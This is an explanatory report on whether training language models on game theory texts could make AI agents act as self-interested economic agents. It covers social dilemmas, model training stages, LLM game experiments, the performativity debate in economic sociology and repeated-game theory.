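# Could training on game theory textbooks make AI agents behave like homo economicus?

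## Homo economicus, equilibrium and how language models are trained

Homo economicus, or economic man, is the agent in textbook economics that chooses consistently to maximise its own payoff. In *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, Camerer and Fehr (2006) call the view that people are rational and self-regarding the canonical model in economics, and add that much evidence challenges it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, relies heavily on this agent, and many students first learn about it there.

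Large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting enormous amounts of text. Some of that text is about game theory: textbooks, lecture notes and exam answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that a 2018 Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma", the best-known game, returned 49,600 results. Training on even a small part of this text exposes a model many times to the statement that defection is the dominant strategy. Companies now also run these models as agents that bid, negotiate or set prices on somebody's behalf. Will such an agent defect when it faces a real prisoner's dilemma?

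Economic sociologists have asked a similar question about people, using the term "performativity" for the claim that economics helps to shape the behaviour it describes. For language models, the answer could plausibly go either way. A student who can prove that defection is dominant may still cooperate with a friend, and a model's training text includes many examples of people cooperating as well as game theory proofs.

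### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the points for each outcome, with yours first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Economists label the four payoffs T for the temptation to defect alone (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any numbers will do as long as T > R > P > S. If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns more than cooperation whatever the other player does. Two players who follow this reasoning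 get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both players defect, one who switches to cooperating gets 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. A game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate is called a social dilemma. Experimenters usually summarise play in these games by the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player cooperates. This analysis assumes a single round; when the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

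With more than two players, the usual social dilemma is the public goods game. Each player starts with an endowment of tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among everyone, including those who put in nothing. Each player's payoff is

(endowment − own contribution) + multiplier × total contributions / group size

where the multiplier is more than 1 and less than the number of players. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Suppose all seven share one pot. A token that goes in becomes 1.6 tokens, and one seventh of that, about 0.23, comes back to the giver. The giver is down 0.77 on every token, no matter what the others do, so contributing nothing is dominant. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 20. If everyone contributes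 everything, the pot of 140 grows to 224 and each player ends with 32. One free-rider among six full contributors does better still, with about 47, and leaves the other six with about 27 each. (The totals that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give are 52 and 40, because their version hands players a further 20 tokens for rewarding or punishing one another.)

### Three things that behaving like homo economicus can mean

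To choose "defect" from the payoff table, a player has to compare the payoffs correctly and care only about its own points. Textbooks generally also assume that each player expects the others to be rational. Camerer (1997) points out in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory* that the field's founding book, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, was about how rational players would play against others they knew to be rational. In the simplest models, which assume that players are both rational and selfish, each player therefore expects the others to be selfish too.

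Equilibrium skill, self-interest and expectation of self-interest are separate properties. Equilibrium skill is the ability to work out best responses and equilibria, whatever one's own aims. Self-interest means giving weight only to one's own payoff. Expectation of self-interest is the belief that other players will maximise only their own payoffs.

An agent can be skilled at solving games, be self-interested or expect others to be self-interested without having the other two traits. Suppose people in an office pay for coffee by dropping coins into an unwatched box. Ruth could prove that not paying is the dominant strategy, but she pays because she likes her colleagues to have coffee, and she assumes they pay too. Tom has never thought about anyone's incentives and couldn't solve even a game with two moves. He assumes everyone else is honest, but he never pays because he likes keeping his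 money. Maria can't solve games either, and she pays every day even though she is sure that all her colleagues cheat. Ruth has only the skill, Tom only the self-interest and Maria only the expectation, whereas homo economicus in the full textbook sense has all three.

Ordinary textbook prose mixes a technique, a way of choosing and a forecast about other people. *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a chapter of an open online textbook, works through a prisoner's dilemma in which both players deviate and get $2 each. Within a few sentences, it contains the dominance argument, regret that two less self-interested players might have had $4 each, and the remark that real people tend to end up at the equilibrium too. A model trained on that page could pick up any of the three but might not pick up all of them, and it is easy to measure one and draw conclusions about another.

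Strictly speaking, game theory requires players to be skilled at getting what they want, but not to be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes an economically rational player as one who can rank outcomes, work out which actions lead to them, and pick the action that leads to the outcome she most prefers, given what the others do. She may prefer any outcome. The entry gives the example of two saints, one who wants to feed the children of Calcutta and one who wants to feed those of Bogotá. An aid agency will give most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. Each saint does best for her children by naming her own city whatever the other does, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma and end up with the smallest donation, even though neither is selfish.

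Conversely, a player who is good at equilibrium reasoning and has kind intentions will cooperate in a game whose money payoffs look like a prisoner's dilemma. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a unit of a free economics textbook, gives the example of two farmers, Anil and Bala, who each choose between a toxic pesticide and a less harmful method of pest control. The pesticide is Anil's dominant strategy if he cares only about his own income, but the less harmful method is dominant if he cares enough about Bala.

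Suppose that, with the payoffs in the table above, a player values each point for the other player at a fraction *a* of a point of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if *a* is above two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so cooperating is better if *a* is above a quarter. Cooperation is therefore dominant when *a* is above two thirds. Strictly speaking, such a player is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, since payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about. But experimenters who test language models state the payoffs in points or dollars, and they are trying to find out how much weight a model's choices give to the other player's points. A model that had learned everything in the CORE Econ unit could still cooperate for sound game-theoretic reasons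 if it valued the other player's points enough.

### Games that separate skill, aims and expectations

The prisoner's dilemma is poorly suited to studying expectations. Because defection is dominant, a self-interested player who knows only its own payoffs will defect whatever it expects the other player to do. In most games, expectations matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player has no reason to play a Nash equilibrium strategy unless she expects the other players to do so too. Four other games recur in the experiments with language models, and in all of them beliefs about the other side matter to at least one player.

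In the **stag hunt**, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. They can catch a stag only if both hunt it, and it is worth 4 to each. Either can catch a hare alone, and it is worth 3. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. A self-interested hunter should hunt stag if the chance that the partner does the same is above three quarters, and hare if it is below.

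In the **trust game**, an investor decides whether to give some money to a trustee. The amount grows, and the trustee then decides whether to return part of it or keep it all. A self-interested trustee keeps it all, so an investor who foresees this never invests. The investor is using backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first.

In the **ultimatum game**, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. In theory, a self-interested responder accepts any positive offer. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recounts that human responders have rejected some positive offers ever since Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze first ran the experiment in 1982.

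In the **beauty contest**, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. But a player who expects the others to average 50 should pick about 33, so winning depends on judging how many steps ahead the other players will reason.

The trustee and the ultimatum responder move last and don't have to predict anyone else's choice, so their choices are fairly direct evidence about self-interest. The stag hunter's choice depends mostly on expectations. The beauty contest tests both skill and expectations, and altruism has little effect on it. The choices of investors and proposers are harder to interpret. A proposer who offers half may be fair-minded, or may be entirely selfish but expect a low offer to be rejected.

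One remedy is to ask players what they expect as well as what they will do. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, and compared its answers with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Cooperating after the first player has cooperated is a sacrifice, because the second player gets R instead of T. GPT-4o chose it 98% of the time and predicted that 67% of others would. The human subjects chose it 31% of the time and predicted 28%. The gap between choices and predictions was 3 points for people and 31 points for GPT-4o, so judging GPT-4o by its moves alone would overestimate its stated trust in others.

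Even here, it is unclear what "not self-interested" means for a language model. GPT-4o's cooperation hardly changed when the experimenters changed the payoffs, whereas people cooperated more when cooperation paid better. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may have been applying a fixed rule, "cooperate when possible", rather than working out what would follow if everyone acted the same way. The terms "self-interest" and "expectation" are best taken as describing a model's choices and stated predictions, without assuming anything about what goes on inside it.

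### How a model learns, stage by stage

Developers train a language model in stages, any of which can include game theory. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the sequence for the Olmo 3 family of models, which has unusually open documentation.

**Pretraining** comes first. The model learns to predict very large amounts of text, one word or piece of a word at a time, and each error slightly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. If the text includes a textbook, the model is trained on it at this stage, along with novels, news reports and forum arguments. Olmo 3 then goes through two more rounds, midtraining and one that extends the length of text it can handle, before it is trained to behave like an assistant.

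**Fine-tuning** is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a response, and the model learns to produce the response by the same word-by-word prediction as before, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. The pairs might be economics problems with worked solutions, or games with the selfish move as the response. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, researchers train the model on generated articles and reports that present a claim as true, for instance that most AI agents defect. This lets them expose the model to claims about other agents without showing it a choice to imitate.

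Developers usually also train models on comparisons between better and worse responses, to make them helpful and harmless. In a separate test about self-driving cars, GPT-4o consistently favoured other people over itself, and Lu and colleagues think general training for helpfulness may be the reason. A released model's moves in a game result from all its training stages, which complicates any attempt to trace its behaviour back to textbooks. If it cooperates, the textbooks may have had no effect, or later training may have covered up their effect.

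In **reinforcement learning with checkable answers**, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result against a fixed rule, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers. It would also suit many game theory exercises, since "find the Nash equilibrium" often has one right answer. This training directly rewards skill at finding equilibria. Whether it also shifts a model's aims is an open empirical question, because a program that checks maths answers does not reward kindness or greed.

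Developers use this method heavily for reasoning models, which learn to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Olmo 3 has a reasoning version and an ordinary instruction-following version. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), both come from the same base model and share a first round of fine-tuning. Comparing them is useful here because their pretraining included the same textbooks, so if they played a social dilemma differently, the cause would have to be their later training.

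Finally, an **in-context lesson** is advice placed in the model's prompt. It affects play without changing the weights, and its direct effect ends when the prompt is gone. Lu and colleagues compare prompting to rewriting an agent's contract, and fine-tuning to choosing an agent with different preferences. In-context lessons are cheap, so researchers use them often, but they are an imperfect substitute for reading a textbook in pretraining. A model that defects with a chapter on dominant strategies in its prompt may be treating the chapter as an instruction. Pretraining two models, one with the game theory and one without, would be a cleaner experiment but would cost vastly more.

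## The performativity thesis in economic sociology

The word "performative" comes from J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who explained it to BBC radio listeners in 1956. MacKenzie and Bamford describe the broadcast in an essay on financial models for the New Left Review. Austin argued that some sentences do something instead of reporting something. A man who answers "I do" at his wedding is getting married, not describing a marriage. Such a sentence is neither true nor false, but it can misfire. "I do" has no effect if the man already has a wife or the officiant has no authority to marry people.

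In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon applied Austin's word "performative" to economics. He held that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions" (quoted in MacKenzie, 2006, *An Engine, Not a Camera*). Callon's definition of economics covered every activity that helps people to understand, analyse or equip markets, which would include accountancy and marketing as well as the university subject.

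Santos and Rodrigues (2009), in *Economics as Social Engineering?*, set out and then criticise Callon's argument that a market can turn people into something like calculating egoists by giving them the right equipment, although they are not so by nature. On Callon's view, homo economicus does exist, "formatted, framed and equipped with prostheses which help him in his calculations". His standard example is a strawberry auction, studied by Garcia-Parpet, that opened in 1981 at Fontaines-en-Sologne in France. Growers and buyers had previously dealt with each other through personal relationships. In the new warehouse, the batches lay side by side and the price came down until somebody bought. Callon attributed the new calculating behaviour to the warehouse, the meter and the bidding rules, not to any change in the growers' characters.

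Santos and Rodrigues, following Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton, distinguish two ways economic theory can change behaviour. Popular versions of the theory can enter common sense and change people's words and norms, or experts can build the theory into policies and institutions that steer what people do. Reading a textbook is closer to the first, but nearly all the sociologists' detailed cases concern institutions. Evidence on whether learning economics changes a person comes mostly from studies of students.

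### MacKenzie's grades of performativity

The Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie made the thesis more precise. In *Is Economics Performative?* (2006), he wrote that to call economics performative is to argue that "it does things" and does not simply describe an outside reality. Because that claim could be very modest or remarkable, MacKenzie divided it into grades.

**Generic performativity** means only that people outside universities use some piece of economics, such as a theory, a procedure or a data set. A telephone company that hires a game theorist before an auction is an example, whether or not the advice makes any difference.

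**Effective performativity** requires that the use of economics makes a difference. Index funds, which buy all the shares in an index instead of trying to pick winners, are an example. They grew out of financial economists' argument in the 1960s that fund managers could not systematically beat the market, and the first ones opened in the early 1970s.

**Barnesian performativity** is the strong form, in which using a model makes the world resemble the model more closely. MacKenzie named it after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who emphasised beliefs that validate themselves. For example, a metal disc is money if everybody treats it as money. Index funds are partly Barnesian too. The Capital Asset Pricing Model, a theory of share prices from the 1960s, implies that all investors hold risky assets in the same proportions. This was obviously false, which troubled William Sharpe, who had developed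 the model. But each person who moves their savings into an index fund brings investors' holdings slightly closer to what the model implies.

**Counterperformativity** is the reverse, in which using a model makes the world resemble it less. Markets often fail to match models, so MacKenzie and Bamford reserve the term for cases where using the model causes the mismatch. Portfolio insurance may be an example. It applied option theory and was meant to keep the value of a fund's investments above a set minimum by selling as prices fell. If many funds sell on the same signal, they drive prices down further and can help cause the kind of crash that is nearly impossible according to the theory.

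The stag hunt is a simpler illustration of the strong grade. If a respected book convinces every hunter that the others will hunt hare, each hunter's best response is to hunt hare too, and the book turns out to be right. The book has changed the hunters' expectations without making them more selfish or better at solving games. It could not have this effect on self-interested players of a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is their best choice whatever they expect the other player to do.

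The hunters' book is what the sociologist Robert K. Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. MacKenzie wanted a different term for two main reasons. Merton's phrase suggests that the effect works only through people's beliefs, whereas a model built into software or a trading routine can affect people who doubt it or have never heard of it. The phrase also suggests that the original belief was false or arbitrary, and MacKenzie denied that just any formula would become true if important people adopted it. If an algebra mistake had led economists to publish option prices twice as high as they should have been, buyers who trusted the formula would have kept losing money to other traders, and the formula would not have lasted.

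### How traders came to use the Black-Scholes-Merton model

MacKenzie's main evidence for the strong grade comes from options. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, by a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (the son of Robert K.) published a theory of what such a right should cost. The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern market for options, opened the same year.

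The central idea is to copy the option using simpler assets. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 tomorrow. An option to buy it tomorrow for $100 will then be worth either $10 or nothing. Ignoring interest, someone who borrows $45, adds $5 and buys half a share will have $55 − $45 = $10 if the share rises, and $45 − $45 = nothing if it falls. Since the half-share and the loan together pay exactly what the option pays, the option should also cost $5. If it costs $6, a trader can sell it, make the copy for $5 and keep a dollar without taking any risk, which economists call arbitrage. Black, Scholes and Merton extended the reasoning to a share whose price moves randomly all the time, which requires the trader to keep adjusting the copy.

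This only works if traders can buy and sell without commission, borrow as much as they like at the riskless rate, and sell borrowed shares without penalty. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, calls these assumptions "wildly unrealistic" for 1973. Commissions were high everywhere. A Federal Reserve rule called Regulation T stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Share lenders kept the proceeds of short sales as collateral and passed on little or none of the interest to the short sellers.

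The model's early results were unimpressive. Black and Scholes tested it against the diaries of a broker in the small, informal New York options market and found an approximate fit, with sellers generally getting better prices than the formula implied. Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, then found that prices on the new Chicago exchange were initially even further from the model than New York prices had been.

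Traders then began to use the formula, and Black sold them printed sheets of theoretical prices. The formula has five inputs: the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility, or how much the share price moves about. The first four are easy to look up. Nobody can observe the volatility directly, but anyone can run the formula backwards from an option's market price to find the volatility that would justify it, called the option's implied volatility. According to the model, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, since they all depend on how much that share moves over the same period.

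Suppose a share trades at $100, the interest rate is zero, and two options on the share expire in three months. The first has a strike price of $100 and trades at about $6, which implies a volatility of 30% a year. The second has a strike price of $110 and trades at about 95 cents, which implies a volatility of only 20%. According to the model, the first is expensive relative to the second, so a trader sells the first and buys the second. Traders called this "spreading". Their trades lower the price of the first option and raise the price of the second, which brings the two implied volatilities closer together.

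Economists testing the model checked for the same thing. Mark Rubinstein, a financial economist who had himself traded options, ran the most thorough tests and found a good fit for Chicago prices between 1976 and 1978. MacKenzie points out that spreading removed the very discrepancies Rubinstein was measuring. This link between trading practice and the test results is the best evidence in the case, and it is much more specific than the claim that the theory was influential.

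Regulation also helped. Options had long been seen as gambling, and the exchange needed the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The exchange's lawyer told MacKenzie that "Black-Scholes was really what enabled the exchange to thrive", because it let people talk about efficient pricing instead of gambling. Regulators also exempted market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, from the borrowing limits of Regulation T as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the amounts the theory recommended for hedging. This use of the model in the rules gave some traders the unlimited borrowing that the model had assumed.

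The fit was even better for options on whole share indices, which appeared in the early 1980s. But on 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. Since then, implied volatility has varied systematically with the strike price, a pattern that traders call the volatility skew, and the original model no longer describes prices well. Traders kept the theory's vocabulary and its general method of copying one asset with others. Portfolio insurance, an application of option theory, may have made the crash worse and so helped to end the theory's success, but MacKenzie concludes that it is impossible to determine how much it contributed.

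MacKenzie uses this rise and fall to argue against the view that the formula was correct all along and traders took a few years to learn it. If that were so, the fit should have lasted. This is a good argument against treating the formula as a timeless truth about options, but a weaker argument that its use caused the earlier improvement. Commissions were also falling and computers were making trading cheaper, and both changes would have brought the market closer to the model's assumptions anyway.

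The traders changed less than the prices did. They were already trying to make money before they saw Black's sheets. *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) traces the history of the Chicago options exchange, and Santos and Rodrigues quote its conclusion that the traders "never became morally atomistic". Reciprocity, generosity and reputation still counted on the trading floor. MacKenzie and Millo thought economics had configured a passable homo economicus "cognitively", but left open whether anyone could do so morally. In this report's terms, the traders gained something like equilibrium skill, with much help from printed sheets, but there is no sign that their self-interest increased.

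### Objections to the thesis

Some critics object to the word "performativity" itself. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, argues that sociologists have confused constitution with causation. Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances constitutes making a promise. Publishing a model of a market doesn't create the market in this sense, because people still have to learn the model, apply it, persuade others and invest money, and these steps are ordinary causes and effects. Mäki notes that on MacKenzie's definitions, physics would also perform bridges. Austin's term does apply within markets, for instance when a trader makes a contract by saying "done", and Mäki complains that the broader usage makes such cases harder to pick out.

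The philosopher of economics Francesco Guala had defended the thesis by suggesting that economics partly works as a norm for people in markets, much as a priest's words give a couple new powers and obligations. Mäki replies that the priest's words make the marriage, whereas presenting a model with a rational egoist in it makes nobody a rational egoist. It may only encourage some of the audience to behave like one. Mäki seems to be right about this, and MacKenzie had already replaced an earlier label, "Austinian performativity", with "Barnesian". But the objection does little to weaken the factual claim. Mäki explicitly leaves the empirical evidence aside and accepts that economic theorising has many consequences for the economy, so if the connection is causal, its defenders need causal evidence.

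Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, argues that the Black-Scholes-Merton model never became self-fulfilling, and that the 1987 crash proves the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. MacKenzie could reply that the strong grade only requires prices to become more like the model's, for a time and to some degree. Traders who used the formula could move option prices, but they could not make share prices follow the random walk that the model assumes, in which enormous daily falls practically never happen. Option prices may therefore have matched the formula for a decade even though its assumption about share prices was wrong. On this reading, Brisset is right about the theory as a whole, but MacKenzie can still be right about option prices.

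Historians have also found that traders priced options methodically long before 1973. Sotiropoulos and Rutterford (2014), in *Performativity and Financial Markets*, describe an 1896 pamphlet by Leonard Higgins on the London market. Higgins recorded weekly share prices from 1888 to 1894, calculated how far each share had moved on average over periods of up to three months, and used the result as the fair value of a combined right to buy or sell. Dealers then added margins for costs, interest, profit and unforeseen risks. They also knew how to convert one type of option into another by buying or selling the underlying shares. Higgins said that many professionals would learn nothing new from the pamphlet. Haug and Taleb (2011), in *Option traders use (very) sophisticated heuristics, never the Black-Scholes-Merton formula*, argue that the formula was already well known, that Black, Scholes and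 Merton only supplied a new argument for it, and that traders adjust it by rules of thumb in ways that contradict the theory.

Sotiropoulos and Rutterford do not think that this refutes the performativity thesis. They point out that Callon had always included practical know-how under "economics", so Higgins's dealers were performing their market too, with a different body of knowledge. But if every method that traders have ever used counts as economics, the thesis no longer settles whether an academic theory can change what people do. MacKenzie could more usefully reply that Chicago prices in 1973 were far from the formula's and later came close to them. Traders may have had sophisticated methods of their own in 1973, but those methods were evidently not producing the model's prices.

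The weaker grades all face the same difficulty. A market exists only as long as people keep trading in it, and what they think they are doing is part of what it is. People "perform" every social practice in this sense, including parliaments and chess clubs, so it is not a new finding that they perform markets. Santos and Rodrigues argue that Callon alternates between a strong thesis that is too demanding and a weak one that is trivially true. Their example is Norwegian fishing, where the government limited catches and gave fishermen quotas that they could sell. Callon wrote that the reform had turned the fishermen into *homines economici*. According to Santos and Rodrigues, nobody had shown that the fishermen now calculated and maximised, and Callon inferred it from the existence of the market instead of proving it.

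### The American spectrum auctions

The case in this literature closest to game theory is the sale of radio frequencies in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) awarded licences through hearings until 1982 and then by lottery, which let winners with no interest in using a licence sell it at a profit. In 1993 Congress told the FCC to design an auction. The FCC asked academic game theorists for help, and telephone companies hired their own.

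The auction design the FCC adopted in 1994 offered many licences at once, each with its own price, over many rounds. A company that wanted neighbouring regions could watch the prices, assemble a set, and switch to another set if its favourite became too expensive. Bidders had to pay deposits to show they were serious. The FCC announced the bids after every round, so companies could learn from each other's estimates and were less likely to overpay. The main alternative was a combinatorial auction, in which companies bid for whole packages. The sales raised billions of dollars, and *Fortune* magazine called them a triumph for game theory.

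Santos and Rodrigues report the dispute between Guala and the historian Edward Nik-Khah over how much of this was due to game theory. Nik-Khah, who worked from the FCC's archives, argues that theory could not settle which format was best and that the telephone companies' commercial interests clearly played a major role in the choice. The companies' game theorists lobbied for rules that would suit their clients. Guala replies that theory and laboratory experiments helped show that the chosen design was better than its main competitor, and that Nik-Khah's account does not affect the performativity thesis.

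The designers' own statements support Nik-Khah on one important point. The game theorists McAfee and McMillan wrote that "no theorem exists" that specifies the best form for such an auction, mainly because existing theory did not account for some licences being worth more together and others being able to replace one another. The designers filled the gaps with judgement and guesswork, and experimental economists turned the pieces of the design into working software and tested it on people in laboratories. Santos and Rodrigues think economics and company interests probably both affected the result. Callon accepted that the auction was a patchwork of rival programmes. Philip Mirowski and Nik-Khah suggest, more harshly, that the game theory may have been an empty gloss on a process that would have ended in much the same way without it, a view MacKenzie mentions as a warning.

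The results were also mixed. Nik-Khah lists buyers who defaulted on their payments, "small" businesses that were fronts for large companies' money, and a wave of mergers and bankruptcies that concentrated the licences among a few owners. Peter Cramton, an economist who viewed the auctions more favourably, remarked that any auction would look good compared with the FCC's earlier methods, and that nobody could say exactly how efficient the auctions had been.

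Regardless of who is right about influence, the auctions are a poor example of Barnesian performativity. No theory had predicted how companies would bid in an auction of this kind, so there was no prediction for their behaviour to move towards. It is also hard to believe that the auctions taught large telephone companies to pursue their own interests. They had long done so, and they continued to do so in ways that the rules did not provide for. Pacific Bell, for example, used an adviser, the game theorist Paul Milgrom, to improve its strategy for pursuing aims it already had. He went on television to say that the company expected to win in California and that rival bidders would have the opportunity "to become discouraged".

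### What the strong thesis needs as evidence

Anyone who claims that a model has made behaviour more like itself has to establish three things.

1. **People used the model.** Black's price sheets and the exemption from Regulation T show this for options. It has to be the particular model in question, since the general prestige of economics, or the fact that a market exists, is compatible with almost any explanation.
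2. **Behaviour moved towards the model.** This takes a definite prediction and measurements from before and after. Even for options it was difficult. Rubinstein found contracts on the same Polaroid share trading at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share itself stood still at $37.50, and had to average prices and discard the start and end of each trading day. For homo economicus, the researcher also has to decide whether the prediction concerns equilibrium skill, self-interest or expectation of self-interest.
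3. **The use caused the move.** A change in the right direction is consistent with performativity, as MacKenzie acknowledges, but something else may have produced it. Spreading is persuasive because it is a known mechanism that acts on the very quantity that changed. The falling cost of trading remains a rival explanation, and so does the possibility that traders were independently working their way towards similar prices.

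MacKenzie writes that the ideal test of causation would compare the same process with and without the economics. Researchers can't observe Chicago in the 1970s without Black's sheets. They can come somewhat closer to the ideal test by comparing students who do and don't take an economics course, and closer still by training one of two copies of a language model on the economics and comparing the two.

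## What game theory textbooks recommend and how text could change a model's behaviour

To tell whether training has moved a model towards game theory, a researcher has to know what game theory predicts. It predicts defection in a single prisoner's dilemma and in one that both players know will last ten rounds, but not when the players may always meet again, as a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent probably will. People who worry about textbooks usually assume that it predicts defection in all of these cases.

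### One round and ten rounds

With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), defection is dominant in a single round for a player who cares only about its own points. In *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a chapter of the textbook *Games and Information*, Rasmusen (2006) uses backward induction to show that such players also defect in every round of a repeated game if everyone knows when it will end. The threat of later punishment doesn't prevent this. In a ten-round game, nothing follows round ten, so both players defect then, whatever has happened before. In round nine, both know this, so cooperating can't lead to cooperation later, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends with 10 points, but would have had 30 if both had cooperated throughout.

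Rasmusen also shows that no Nash equilibrium of the ten-round game produces any cooperation. But constant defection is no longer a dominant strategy, because some opponents reward cooperation. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. Suppose you can either defect in every round or follow grim trigger for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Against grim trigger, the cooperative plan earns 32 points and constant defection earns 14. Against a player who always defects, the cooperative plan earns 9 and constant defection earns 10. If the opponent must be one or the other, the cooperative plan has the higher expected score whenever the chance of facing grim trigger is above one in nineteen.

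The textbook result for ten rounds therefore requires each player to be nearly certain that the other is selfish and reasons in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a player who is sure that the other is rational may still cooperate if she thinks the other might believe that she isn't sure. The argument also requires both players to keep expecting defection in the next round, even after a long run of cooperation. A self-interested agent that can work out equilibria, but doesn't expect the other player to be self-interested, could sensibly cooperate for most of the game.

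According to the encyclopedia, real players also behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds. The game theorist Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950 and found that neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as backward induction implies.

### When play may go on indefinitely

Suppose that after every round there is a fixed chance δ (delta) of another. Economists call δ the discount factor. The mathematics is the same if another round is certain but a point in it is worth only δ of a point now. Backward induction fails because there is no last round to start from. A known upper limit, even a very distant one, would make it work again, so telling a model that the game "will stop by round 100 at the latest" sets a different problem from telling it that each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another.

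Suppose the other player follows grim trigger. Cooperating for ever earns, on average,

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

Defecting earns T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so it has no net benefit if the players can expect at least one more round on average (a δ of at least 0.5). At a δ of 0.9, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. Grim trigger's threat is also credible, because once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best response is to defect too.

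Grim trigger is only one of many equilibria. Under the folk theorem, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough, there is no known last round, and each player gets more on average than the minimum the others could hold them to. In this prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1 point a round. Constant cooperation (3 points each) qualifies, and so does taking turns to defect (2.5 each). Constant defection remains an equilibrium too. Mailath and Samuelson give a full treatment with proofs in *Repeated Games and Reputations*. Rasmusen concludes that, in an infinitely repeated game, it is meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in equilibrium.

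A model that had absorbed all of Rasmusen's chapter would defect in a single-round game and in every round of a ten-round game against an opponent it considered equally rational. In an open-ended game, it might cooperate or defect, depending on the discount factor δ and what it expected its opponent to do. A model that had only learned to associate the words "prisoner's dilemma" with defection would defect in all three cases. Experimenters can tell the two models apart by changing the length of the game, but not by testing a single round.

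Cooperation in an open-ended game is also poor evidence of kindness. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) quotes David Hume, who learned to do another man a service "without bearing him any real kindness" because he foresaw that the man would return it.

### Expectations that fulfil themselves

The folk theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, which depends largely on what they expect. Suppose δ is 0.75 and each player can choose only grim trigger or constant defection. The following table shows the average payoffs over the whole game, with yours first.

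| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You play grim trigger** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **You always defect** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

The repeated game is now a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because grim trigger is the best response to grim trigger and constant defection is the best response to constant defection. Skyrms makes this point with slightly different numbers, and concludes that the prospect of future rounds doesn't solve the problem of cooperation, because the players still need some trust. How much they need depends on δ. With the payoffs here and a δ of 0.75, grim trigger is the better choice if the chance that the other player uses it too is above 20%. That threshold is 50% at a δ of 0.6 and about 6% at 0.9.

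The ordinary stag hunt gives each hunter 4 for a joint stag, nothing for a lone attempt and 3 for a hare. It requires much more trust, since hunting stag is the better choice only if the chance that the other hunts stag is above 0.75. As Skyrms notes, a hunter doesn't have to be a pessimist to choose hare. One who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

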